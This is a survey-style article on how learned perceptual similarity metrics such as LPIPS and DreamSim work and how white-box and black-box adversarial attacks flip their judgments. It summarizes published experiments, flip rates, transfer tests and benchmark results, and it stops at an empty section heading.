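# Adversarial vulnerability of learned perceptual similarity metrics such as LPIPS and DreamSim

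## What learned perceptual metrics are and how they can be wrong

A perceptual metric is a function that takes two images and returns a number meant to track how different they look to people. Engineers use these metrics when asking people would take too long, such as when grading an image compressor, training a network to sharpen photographs, or finding copies of a picture in a large collection. Learned perceptual metrics run both images through a neural network, called the backbone, and measure how far apart its internal responses are. The backbone is often a network trained for another purpose. The two main metrics discussed here are LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from 2018, and DreamSim, from 2023. Both agree with human judgment better than older formulas do on ordinary images. But as with neural networks in general, an optimizer that searches over pixel values can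 find images for which their output is badly wrong.

### Why pixel distances disagree with people

The simplest way to compare two images is to subtract them. The L2 distance between images $x$ and $y$ is

$$\|x-y\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2},$$

where $i$ runs over all colour values, three for each pixel. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio common in compression work, puts the same squared error on a logarithmic scale. Both treat every pixel as independent of its neighbours, and people do not look at pictures that way. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, the paper that introduced LPIPS, give blur as an example: it changes the look of an image a great deal and the L2 distance only a little.

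Conversely, shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance with little visible change. If an image consists of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes, alternately black and white, shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. This produces the largest L2 distance possible between two images of that size, but a viewer still sees the same stripes. The effect is less extreme in photographs, where it occurs along edges and in fine texture.

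Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 people pairs of image crops side by side and warned them that one might be shifted. The viewers called the pair the same in 93.3% of responses when there was no shift, 80.7% when the shift was one pixel, and 56.0% when it was two. Ghildyal and Liu then took sets of three small images (a reference and two distorted versions), shifted the distorted versions by one pixel, and counted how often a metric changed its ranking of which was closer to the reference. On images 64 pixels wide, the ranking changed in 12.3% of cases for L2, 13.1% for SSIM (an older hand-designed formula that compares local structure), and 6.8% for LPIPS. On larger images the gap was narrower, with 3.6% for L2 and 2.8% for LPIPS, so the learned metric reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

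LPIPS has a clearer lead on a different task. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) scored metrics on how well their distances predict whether viewers will judge two patches to be identical. Shifting the reference by two pixels lowered the scores of two traditional metrics by about 18 points. It lowered the score of LPIPS by 7 points without its fitted weights and by 3 points with them.

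### How LPIPS computes a distance

An image classifier of the convolutional kind processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces a grid, and at every position on the grid there is a list of numbers, the features, one for each channel. A channel responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a texture. LPIPS feeds both images to the same classifier and compares these lists position by position:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\left\|\,w_l\odot\left(\hat{x}^{\,l}_{ij}-\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

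Here $l$ runs over the chosen layers, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid at layer $l$, and $(i,j)$ is a position on it. The vector $\hat{x}^{\,l}_{ij}$ holds the features of image $x$ at that position, scaled to length one, and $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the same for image $y$. The vector $w_l$ holds one non-negative weight per channel, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The distance is the squared length of the weighted difference between the normalized features, averaged over positions and summed over layers.

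Normalization makes the distance depend only on the mix of patterns at each position, not on how strongly the network responds overall. If every weight is one, each term is a multiple of the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. Zhang and colleagues built versions of LPIPS on three classifiers, AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet, and distances from different versions are not directly comparable. In the documentation for *lpips 0.1.4*, Zhang (2021) makes AlexNet the default for measuring, recommends VGG for training other networks, and asks that papers state which version they used.

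### Fitting the weights to human choices

The weights come from people's choices in a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test. A viewer looks at a reference and two altered versions and picks the one closer to the reference. On the same test, a metric's answer is the version at the smaller distance from the reference.

Zhang and colleagues collected BAPPS, the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset, which contains about 484,000 human judgments on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. They chose small patches so that viewers would judge low-level appearance rather than what the picture shows. The distortions include noise, blur, colour shifts, warping and JPEG compression, applied singly and in pairs, as well as artefacts produced by 96 small neural networks. A separate test portion contains the output of real algorithms for enlarging images, deblurring video, interpolating frames and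 colouring photographs.

In the standard version the classifier stays frozen and only the channel weights change. For each triplet, LPIPS computes the two distances $d_0$ and $d_1$ from the reference. A small auxiliary network $G$ turns this pair into a predicted share of human votes, and training lowers the cross-entropy

$$-h\log G(d_0,d_1)-(1-h)\log\bigl(1-G(d_0,d_1)\bigr),$$

where $h$ is the share of viewers who chose the second version. After each step the procedure sets any negative weight to zero, because a larger difference in some feature should never bring two patches closer together. The AlexNet version has only 1,152 weights. About half of them ended at zero, including nearly 80% of those in the first layer, so a large part of what the early network registers has no direct effect on the distance.

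People voted only on which of two images was closer, and the auxiliary network compensates for the scale of the distances, so training doesn't determine how visible a distance of, say, 0.2 should be. The distortions all came from editing operations or image-processing networks, not from a search for patches on which LPIPS fails.

On BAPPS, a metric's score for each example is the fraction of the five viewers who agree with its choice. If four viewers in five prefer the first version, a metric that picks it gets 80%, but a person drawn from the same population agrees with the others only $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time. The human score of 73.9% is therefore the average agreement between people, and a metric could in principle beat it. Chance is 50%, pixel L2 scores 63.2%, and the frozen-backbone versions of LPIPS score between 69.2% and 70.0%, which closes more than half of the gap between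 L2 and the human score.

Training the whole network on the human votes raised accuracy on distortions like those in the training data, but it did slightly worse on the output of real algorithms than fitting only the weights on the network's features. So even on ordinary images, fitting one set of human judgments more closely did not fully carry over to another.

### DreamSim and whole images

LPIPS compares textures and colours at matching positions, so it is poorly suited to comparing two pictures of the same kind of dog in different poses. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) sought a metric for mid-level similarities in layout, pose, shape and content. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to create 100,000 triplets, each showing a single category of object or scene. They then ran up to ten rounds of 2AFC voting, dropping a triplet once its votes were no longer unanimous.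 The remaining 20,019 triplets, with about seven votes each, make up the NIGHTS dataset.

DreamSim takes its features from three vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. DINO learned from images without labels. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and OpenCLIP is an open-source counterpart of CLIP. Each network condenses the whole image into one vector, and DreamSim joins the three into a single long vector $f(x)$. The distance is

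$$D(x,y)=1-\frac{f(x)\cdot f(y)}{\|f(x)\|_2\,\|f(y)\|_2},$$

one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: zero when they point the same way, one when they are at right angles. Unlike LPIPS, the formula has no grid of positions in it.

Fu and colleagues then tuned the networks on NIGHTS with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small additions to them, equal to about 0.67% of each model's size. If viewers preferred the second version, the loss for a triplet is $\max(0,\;0.05-(D_0-D_1))$, where $D_0$ and $D_1$ are the distances of the first and second versions from the reference. If they preferred the first, the difference changes sign. The loss is zero once the preferred version is closer by at least 0.05. Like LPIPS, the metric is trained to rank the two versions, not to measure how visible their differences from the reference are.

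The joined features agreed with viewers on 90.8% of NIGHTS test triplets before tuning and 96.2% after. DreamSim's BAPPS score in the table comes from *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025).

| Metric | BAPPS (%) | NIGHTS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error (L2 on BAPPS, PSNR on NIGHTS) | 63.2 | 57.1 |
| SSIM | 63.1 | 57.3 |
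| LPIPS, AlexNet version | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| DreamSim | 73.1 | 96.2 |
| People | 73.9 | unanimous by selection |

The columns can't be compared directly, because BAPPS keeps the triplets on which people disagree, while NIGHTS discarded about four fifths of its candidates to remove such triplets. DreamSim's score of 96% means that it handles cases where viewers all give the same answer at a glance. The two metrics also reflect different ideas of similarity. When Fu and colleagues altered the NIGHTS images, mirroring the reference changed DreamSim's decisions less than removing its colour or shading did, and replacing the foreground with noise changed them more than replacing the background did. Whether a mirrored photograph counts as similar to the original depends on the purpose.

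### False differences and missed differences

In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) set two conditions for a perceptual metric to be right. The distance should be large whenever people see a large difference between two images, and small whenever people find them similar.

Each condition can fail by itself. A *false difference* is a large distance between two images that look the same to people. A *missed difference* is a small distance between two images that look clearly different. Pixel L2 produces both errors even without an attacker. The shifted stripes are a false difference, and a heavily blurred photograph can be a missed difference.

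A 2AFC score does not distinguish overstated distances from understated ones. If viewers pick the first version and the metric ranks the second as closer, the metric may have overstated the distance to the first or understated the distance to the second, and either mistake counts as one error. The score is also an average over the images in the dataset, while Kettunen and colleagues' conditions apply to every pair of images, including pairs that no camera or compressor would produce. A metric can therefore score well on BAPPS or NIGHTS and still violate both conditions. Optimizers find pairs that violate them for both LPIPS and DreamSim.

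Neither metric comes with a unit of visibility, so an experimenter has to choose a reference for calling a distance "large" or "small", such as the typical distance between two unrelated photographs. Human judgments of similarity are also firm only at the extremes. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is closer to a red square or to a blue circle to show that people can hold several kinds of similarity in mind at once. The clearest evidence of failure therefore comes from pairs that viewers can hardly tell apart and from pairs that nobody would confuse.

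Which failure does the damage depends on the use:

- **Evaluation.** Researchers report LPIPS to show that a method produces faithful images. *Real-Time Radiance Fields for Single-Image Portrait View Synthesis* (2023), on generating new views of a face from one photograph, found PSNR and SSIM unreliable because a slight misalignment changed them strongly, while LPIPS barely moved. Either failure can distort such a comparison.
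- **Training losses.** A network that restores images can learn by reducing its LPIPS distance from the correct picture. Kettunen and colleagues call this a potentially adversarial situation even though nobody intends harm, because training lowers the distance by whatever route is open, and a missed difference is such a route.
- **Search and filtering.** Fu and colleagues use DreamSim to retrieve similar images, Croce and colleagues discuss filtering out unsafe pictures and finding copyright infringements, and Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, add copy detection. A false difference lets an altered copy slip past the check. A missed difference can make an unrelated picture match.
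- **Limits on attacks.** Some researchers let an attacker change an image freely as long as its LPIPS distance from the original stays under a threshold.

### The vocabulary of attacks

A threat model states which changes an attacker may make to an input and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks along similar lines. The 2019 paper argues that a robustness claim without a threat model is often not falsifiable. For a perceptual metric, the attacker's goal may be to make two similar images score as different, to make two different images score as similar, or to reverse a 2AFC choice. The threat model must also specify which image the attacker controls. Croce and colleagues alter the reference because it is used in both comparisons of a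 2AFC choice.

The change is usually limited by a pixel bound. Let $\delta$ be what the attacker adds to the image, with colour values running from 0 to 1. An L-infinity bound requires $\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$, so no colour value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. An L2 bound requires $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon$, which limits the total change but not how it is spread across the image. Croce and colleagues test with $\varepsilon=4/255$ for L-infinity, which is four steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, and with $\varepsilon=3$ for L2. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 bound of 3 allows an attacker to move every value by about two brightness steps, or to turn only three black pixels white. The L-infinity bound allows the first change but not the second. Both bounds are rough approximations of what people will not notice, since the one-pixel shift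 can exceed either bound without being noticeable.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model. In a grey-box attack, some part is missing, and in a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs or nothing at all. But *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses a separate label, no-box, for an attacker with no direct access. The same paper explains that white-box tests have become the norm because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately. White-box access to LPIPS is easy to get, because anyone can download the metric with its weights. A search engine that uses a public backbone over a private collection is a grey-box case, because the attacker can compute gradients through the backbone but does not know which images the query will be compared with.

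Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to carry out a white-box attack. The attacker picks a quantity $L$ to increase, for instance the distance between the original and the altered image, and repeats one update:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\bigl(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\bigr)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives, for every colour value, the direction in which a small change raises $L$. The sign function keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps the result in the allowed set by clipping any change larger than $\varepsilon$ and any colour outside the valid range. This form is for L-infinity bounds. For L2, the step follows the gradient itself, and $\Pi$ shrinks $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer. For a metric, the distance from an image to itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there vanishes, and an attack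 that tries to raise that distance has to start from a slightly perturbed copy. APGD is a variant that chooses its own step sizes, and Croce and colleagues run it for 100 steps.

The same procedure can be used as a defence, called adversarial training. An attack first finds the altered input that most increases the network's error, and an ordinary training step then reduces the error on that input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates these steps as an inner maximization and an outer minimization. Robust accuracy, the share of test cases the network still answers correctly after an attack, measures the outcome. If the attack is weak, this figure is too high, and a stronger attack can lower it.

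## Experiments that attack the metrics directly

An attack on a metric requires an objective to optimize, a limit on how much the image can change, a set of images, and a rule for counting successes. Researchers have made different choices on all four, so their success rates can't be combined into a single ranking of metrics. In experiments on LPIPS and DreamSim, though, an optimizer with access to the metric's weights has consistently found failures from most of its starting images.

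### Driving the LPIPS distance down and up

Kettunen and colleagues attacked the VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS on 30 photographs from OpenImages, a public collection. To look for missed differences, they took a source photograph $a$ and an unrelated target photograph $b$ and solved

$$\min_x \|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\varepsilon.$$

The optimizer changes the pixels of the image $x$ to bring it closer to the target, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the source under $\varepsilon$. The value of $\varepsilon$ is the LPIPS distance between the source and a slightly noisy copy of it. Any image that meets the constraint therefore differs from the source, as measured by LPIPS, no more than the noisy copy does.

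The attacked images were, in L2 distance, on average 16.2 times as far from the source as the noisy copy for the VGG version, and 15.2 times for SqueezeNet. A large L2 distance doesn't prove that two images look different, since a shifted copy of an image can be far from the original. But this attack pulls the image towards the content of another photograph, and Kettunen and colleagues describe the results as "wildly different" from the source.

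Their other attack looks for false differences by swapping the roles of the two distances:

$$\max_x\; d(a,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|a-x\|_2^2\le\varepsilon.$$

Now the pixels have to stay close to the source while the LPIPS distance grows. Because LPIPS has no unit of visibility, Kettunen and colleagues divided each result by the mean distance between different photographs in their set. The attacked copies reached 3.12 on this scale for the VGG version and 1.74 for SqueezeNet. A barely altered copy of a photograph thus scored about three times as far from the original as an unrelated photograph typically does. (E-LPIPS, the modified metric that the same paper proposes, moved much less under both attacks.)

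Thirty photographs are enough to test LPIPS against the two conditions for a perceptual metric, because each condition covers every pair of images and one clear counterexample breaks it. The averages show that the counterexamples weren't lucky finds. The experiment left out the AlexNet version of LPIPS, the default for measuring, and didn't compare LPIPS with metrics of other designs.

### Flipping a choice that viewers agreed on

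Ghildyal and Liu (2023) compared the metrics' vulnerability to attack in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*. Because a 10% change in one metric's output doesn't mean the same as a 10% change in another's, they counted how often an attack reversed a metric's 2AFC choice. Of the 36,344 triplets in the BAPPS validation set, they kept the 12,227 in which all five viewers had picked the same version as closer to the reference. A slight disturbance shouldn't change the human choice on such a triplet, so a reversal can be treated as the metric's error.

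The attack works on whichever version the metric places closer to the reference, which Ghildyal and Liu call the prey. Let $s_{\text{prey}}$ be its distance from the reference and $s_{\text{other}}$ the distance of the other version. The attack raises

$$J=\left(\frac{s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{other}}+s_{\text{prey}}}-1\right)^2=\left(\frac{s_{\text{prey}}}{s_{\text{other}}+s_{\text{prey}}}\right)^2.$$

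The right-hand form is the square of the prey's share of the two distances. The share starts below one half, and the choice flips when it passes one half, which is when $J$ passes 1/4. Since $s_{\text{other}}$ stays fixed, $J$ rises only if the prey moves away from the reference. Ghildyal and Liu report similar results using the prey's distance itself as the loss. This is expected because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which is the same for both losses.

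The PGD loop runs as follows:

1. Add the current change $\delta$, which starts at zero, to the prey, and clip the colours to the valid range.
2. Measure the distance of the result from the reference. If it exceeds $s_{\text{other}}$, stop and count a flip.
3. Otherwise compute the gradient of $J$ and move every colour value by 0.001 in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip the total change to at most 0.03 in either direction and return to step 1, for up to 30 rounds.

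The prey already differs from the reference, so the gradient is usable from the start. Colour values here run from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.03 is 1.5% of the range, or 3.8 levels on the usual 256-level scale, close to the 4/255 that Croce and colleagues use. Thirty steps of 0.001 add up to 0.03, so the clipping in step 4 hardly matters, and many attacks stop well before the limit.

The table gives the results for six metrics. WaDIQaM-FR is a neural network trained to predict quality ratings, and DISTS compares the structure and texture of network features and is designed to tolerate small distortions. The flip rates cover only triplets on which the metric agreed with the viewers before the attack. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the robust accuracy, which is the share of all 12,227 triplets that the metric still gets right after PGD.

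| Metric | Right before attack (%) | Flipped by PGD (%) | Flipped by changing one pixel (%) | Right after PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7 | 24 | 43 | 61 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 54 | 18 | 38 |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3 | 100 | 31 | 0.1 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4 | 78 | 82 | 20 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8 | 88 | 66 | 11 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 21 | 67 | 72 |

The L2 row is a useful baseline. By the triangle inequality, a change of a given length can't alter an L2 distance by more than that length, so L2 has no hidden weakness for an optimizer to exploit. It still loses 24% of its correct choices, because the two versions in those triplets lie at nearly equal distances from the reference. Some flips are therefore unavoidable in this design. The evidence against LPIPS is how much more accuracy it loses than L2, since it starts 10 to 13 points more accurate and ends 40 to 50 points less accurate.

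Before attack, DISTS is about as accurate as LPIPS, and it keeps most of that accuracy under PGD, so reliance on network features can't fully explain the vulnerability. But altering a single pixel flips two thirds of DISTS's correct choices and fewer than a third of WaDIQaM-FR's, even though PGD defeats WaDIQaM-FR completely. A metric can therefore look robust because the experiment used an attack that works poorly on it.

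The PGD figures for LPIPS are also too low. When Ghildyal and Liu raised the step size from 0.001 to 0.00375 and kept the limit at 0.03, the flip rate rose to 88% for the AlexNet version and 94% for VGG. For L2 it rose only from 24% to 25%, which suggests that the smaller step size had already produced nearly every possible flip. The rerun didn't include DISTS, so the 21% for DISTS may also be too low. FGSM, which takes one large step along the gradient, flips fewer choices within the same limit, 50% for AlexNet and 68% for VGG.

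The metric's choice was far easier to flip on triplets where it had disagreed with the viewers, and for AlexNet it flipped in 99% of these cases. The two LPIPS distances in those triplets differed by only 0.024 on average, compared with 0.169 where the metric and viewers agreed. Because each triplet has only two possible answers, flipping a wrong choice makes it right, so these flips are evidence of how the metric handles close calls but not of damage to its accuracy.

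All of these attacks push a good match away from the reference. Ghildyal and Liu also ran the attack in reverse on the AlexNet version of LPIPS, altering the image that every viewer had called the worse match so that it moved closer to the reference. This flipped 59.9% of the metric's correct choices, with changes of about the same size that left the image looking much as it did before. Small changes can therefore make LPIPS either overstate or understate a distance, though understating it appears to be somewhat harder.

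### Whether a viewer would notice

The argument depends on the altered image looking unchanged, and the evidence for that is weaker. Kettunen and colleagues used a small L2 distance to represent visual similarity. Ghildyal and Liu set the limit of 30 rounds after looking at attacked images themselves, and reported the root mean square error (RMSE) between the image before and after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 255. Successful PGD attacks on LPIPS had a mean RMSE of 1.3 for AlexNet and 1.0 for VGG. Neither study had a panel of viewers judge the attacked images.

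RMSE is L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values, and it has the same faults. Turning one black pixel white in a patch of 64 by 64 pixels gives an RMSE of $255/\sqrt{4096}\approx 4.0$, and brightening every pixel by four steps gives the same figure. The white dot would be plain to see on a dark background, but the brightening probably would not. There is still good reason to think PGD's changes are invisible, because no colour value moves by more than about four steps, although fine noise of that size might show in a smooth patch of sky. The case is weaker for the one-pixel attack, because Ghildyal and Liu accepted a single changed pixel as "suitably imperceptible" and the table counts all of those flips.

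Five viewers can all agree on a triplet even when a sizable minority of people would disagree with them. If 80% of people would prefer one version, five people chosen at random would all pick it in $0.8^5\approx 33\%$ of cases. The 12,227 triplets must therefore include some on which people differ, and a flip on those isn't a gross mistake.

Ghildyal and Liu also shrank the BAPPS patches from 256 to 64 pixels a side, which is a further concern. They partly addressed both concerns by using a second dataset, the test set of PieAPP, another learned metric. They took 1,381 triplets from its 40 reference images and their distorted versions, all triplets in which more than 85% of people preferred the same version, and ran PGD at two sizes. The figures are again the shares of correct choices that the attack flipped.

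| Metric | 64 by 64 pixels (%) | 256 by 256 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 14.0 | 6.1 |
| SSIM | 43.0 | 36.8 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 84.7 | 73.3 |
| DISTS | 12.0 | 3.7 |

With clearer human preferences and larger images, attacks no longer flip many of L2's and DISTS's correct choices, but they still flip nearly three quarters of LPIPS's. This is better evidence against LPIPS than the larger BAPPS experiment, because close calls explain little of the result.

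On a third dataset, 5,220 triplets of 768 by 768 pixel images from a learned image compression competition, PGD flipped 99.7% of the correct choices of LPIPS, 98.1% of those of SSIM and 80.2% of those of L2. Ghildyal and Liu suspect that the two versions in each triplet are close together, which would make the choices easy to flip, and the high L2 figure supports this. The test shows that the attack still works on larger images, but the 99.7% can't be read as a measure of how bad LPIPS is.

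### DreamSim

Since DreamSim responds to content and layout more than to fine texture, one might hope that faint pixel noise affects it less. Ghazanfari and colleagues tested that on the NIGHTS triplets with APGD, using L2 limits and altering only the reference image. If $D_{\text{near}}$ is the distance from the reference to the version that viewers preferred, and $D_{\text{far}}$ the distance to the other, the attack raises the cross-entropy loss

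$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-(D_{\text{far}}-D_{\text{near}})}\bigr).$$

The loss grows as the gap between the two distances shrinks and then turns negative, which flips the choice. Adding noise to the reference changes both distances, so the attacker can use the same noise to bring the wrong version closer and push the right one away. Ghildyal and Liu's attack could change only one distance.

Ghazanfari and colleagues ran the same test on DreamSim and on tuned versions of each of its three backbones alone. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

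| Features | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (all three) | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5 | 72.3 | 42.3 | 11.8 | 3.3 |
| CLIP | 93.9 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 allows an average change of about a third of a brightness step per colour value, which is enough to halve DreamSim's score. An ordinary image file has 256 levels per colour and can't store fractions of a step. An attacker who had to save the picture could instead change about one value in nine by a full step within the same limit, but this might work less well. At radius 2 the average change is 1.3 steps, so rounding matters much less, and the score is below 1%.

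Combining three networks did not protect DreamSim against attack. Without an attack, it is more accurate than any of the three, but at radius 0.5 its accuracy falls far below that of DINO and OpenCLIP. This is probably because an attacker can change the direction of the combined feature vector by altering whichever part is easiest to change, which here is the part from CLIP.

Croce and colleagues repeated the test independently and got nearly the same result, 0.9% at L2 radius 3. They measured 0.5% on NIGHTS with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. On BAPPS, DreamSim's score fell from 73.1% without an attack to 0.0% under either limit. A score near zero means that the attacker can find noise that produces the wrong answer for almost every triplet, not that the metric does worse than chance on ordinary images.

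A tiny shift in distance can flip a choice, so Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked the distance itself. They used PGD to alter copies of 500 ImageNet photographs, within an L2 radius of 1, so that each copy's features moved as far as possible from the original's. The mean DreamSim distance between original and copy rose to about 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees between the feature vectors. To illustrate such distances, theyTook attacked NIGHTS images and found other pictures at the same DreamSim distance from the originals. Those pictures showed plainly different things, while the attacked copies looked identical to the originals.

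These attacks all cause false differences or flipped choices. The evidence for missed differences comes from an experiment on CLIP. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it freely to maximize the cosine similarity between its CLIP features and those of a given photograph. The result was noise with no recognizable content. DreamSim may well share this failure, since two of its three backbones come from the CLIP family, but the experiment tested only CLIP.

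### Newer benchmarks

Larger benchmarks have since applied the same procedure to many metrics and attacks. The MSU Metrics Robustness Benchmark covers more than 40 quality metrics and nine attacks, and since September 2024 it has included metrics that compare an image with a reference. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 defences against 14 attacks, but it does not bear on LPIPS because its nine metrics rate a single image without a reference.

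*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) presents a new reference-based metric of the same name and compares it with LPIPS and with TOPIQ, a strong metric from 2024. One test uses KADID-10k, a set of 10,125 distorted images with human quality ratings, and scores each metric by Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when a metric puts the images in the same order as people do and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The L-infinity limit is 8/255, twice the limit in most of the experiments above.

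| Metric, without any defence | No attack | FGSM | C&W | AutoAttack | FACPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.542 | 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.496 |
| TOPIQ | 0.938 | 0.524 | 0.284 | 0.269 | 0.512 |
| BiRQA | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.350 | 0.503 |

C&W is an optimization attack named after Carlini and Wagner, AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that includes APGD, and FACPA specifically targets quality metrics. All three metrics lose most of their agreement with people under the stronger attacks. The newer designs agree with people more before an attack but only slightly more under C&W and AutoAttack, so eight years of accuracy gains added little robustness.

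On BAPPS, LPIPS fell from 74.2% to 10.2% under the C&W attack, TOPIQ from 78.4% to 32.0%, and BiRQA from 79.4% to 35.0%. The starting LPIPS figure is higher than the 69.8% usually given for the AlexNet version, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with results from other papers.

The wider limit makes the results harder to interpret. Noise of 8/255 can be visible, and Gushchin and colleagues assume only that the changes are invisible or slightly visible. They point out that an image's true quality rating, unlike its object label, shifts a little when the image gets noisier, so part of a change in score could be correct. That can't explain an attack that raises the measured quality, since added noise rarely improves a picture.

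### Attacks without the metric's weights

Most of the figures so far come from white-box attacks, which are realistic for a metric that anyone can download. They are less informative about a company's private metric, because an attacker who can only submit images and see their scores has to search by trial and error. Ghildyal and Liu's one-pixel attack does this with differential evolution, which keeps a pool of candidate changes, recombines them and retains those that score best. On patches of 64 by 64 pixels, it flipped 82% of the correct choices made by LPIPS with AlexNet, more than PGD did at the smaller step size.

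Gushchin and colleagues tried two other black-box attacks, Square Attack and Parsimonious, on the full BAPPS test with the 8/255 limit. These lowered LPIPS's score from 74.2% to about 51%, while the best white-box attack lowered it to 10.2%. TOPIQ and BiRQA scored between 54% and 58% under the same two attacks. Attacks are much less effective without access to the gradients, but they still leave the metrics not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

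An attacker with no access at all can build the image on a public metric and hope that it also fools the private one. To test such transfer, Ghildyal and Liu used an attack called stAdv, which leaves the colours alone and moves the pixels. Every pixel gets a small displacement, and the new image takes its colours from the displaced positions, blending neighbouring pixels where a position falls between them. The optimizer lowers

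$$50\left(\frac{s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{other}}+s_{\text{adv}}}\right)^2+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}},$$

where $s_{\text{adv}}$ is the distance of the warped image from the reference. The first term falls as that distance grows. The second adds up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes uneven stretching, while a uniform shift of the whole image costs nothing.

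The attack flipped 4,658 of the 11,303 correct choices made by LPIPS with AlexNet, or 41%. Ghildyal and Liu discarded every result with an RMSE above 3, which left 3,327, and then removed those in which they could see a change. They tested the remaining 2,726 images on other metrics, first as they were and then after applying rounds of PGD against AlexNet LPIPS. For comparison, they ran PGD alone on the unwarped originals. The table gives the share of each metric's correct choices that flipped. PIM is the metric from *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, SwinIQA is built on a transformer, and ST-LPIPS is the shift-tolerant variant that Ghildyal and Liu had developed earlier.

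| Metric under test | Warp only (%) | Warp + 10 rounds of PGD (%) | Warp + 20 rounds of PGD (%) | 20 rounds of PGD only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| SSIM | 4 | 16 | 26 | 21 |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 3 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| LPIPS, SqueezeNet | 5 | 21 | 35 | 26 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 6 | 28 | 43 | 35 |
| ST-LPIPS, AlexNet | 4 | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| DISTS | 6 | 21 | 33 | 24 |
| PIM-1 | 31 | 33 | 39 | 33 |
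| SwinIQA | 11 | 15 | 21 | 15 |

The warp alone hardly transfers to most of these metrics. It flips 3% to 6% of their choices, close to the 4% for plain L2, which has no learned features to share with LPIPS. PIM is the clearest exception at 31%, although its designers built it to tolerate small shifts. Pixel noise transfers better and accounts for most of the combined attack's transfer. Twenty rounds of PGD alone flip 35% of choices for the VGG version of LPIPS, more than the warp combined with ten rounds, and adding the warp to the twenty rounds raises this to 43%.

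PGD attacks that used WaDIQaM-FR's own weights reversed nearly all of its choices, while noise made for LPIPS reversed 9%. A metric's resistance to attacks made for other metrics is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who has its weights.

The selection of images probably favours the attacker. All 2,726 had already flipped LPIPS with a small warp, so many are likely to be close calls for other metrics too. Ghildyal and Liu's second transfer test, on the PieAPP images at 256 by 256 pixels, supports this. Twenty rounds of PGD flipped 635 of 1,184 correct choices for LPIPS with AlexNet. On those 635 triplets, the same altered images flipped 11.4% of the correct choices made by the VGG version, 4.0% of those made by DISTS and 0.4% of those made by L2. At this size, the warp at its usual setting flipped only 2.4% of choices for AlexNet LPIPS itself, compared with 88.5%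 when the same pictures were 64 pixels wide. Giving the first term of the loss twenty times the weight raised the 2.4% to 47.8%, but made the changes to the images larger.

Checking several metrics helps catch an attack only if the attack doesn't transfer to all of them. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), a paper on attacks designed to be hard to notice, reports nine quality measures, including LPIPS and DISTS, on the grounds that optimization can fool any single one. On the PieAPP images, using several metrics would work well against an attacker who targeted only LPIPS, since DISTS would usually still be correct. It offers less protection on small patches, where the two metrics fail together more often. An attacker who knows which measures are in use can also include all the differentiable ones in the objective.

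## What mathematics explains and what it can guarantee

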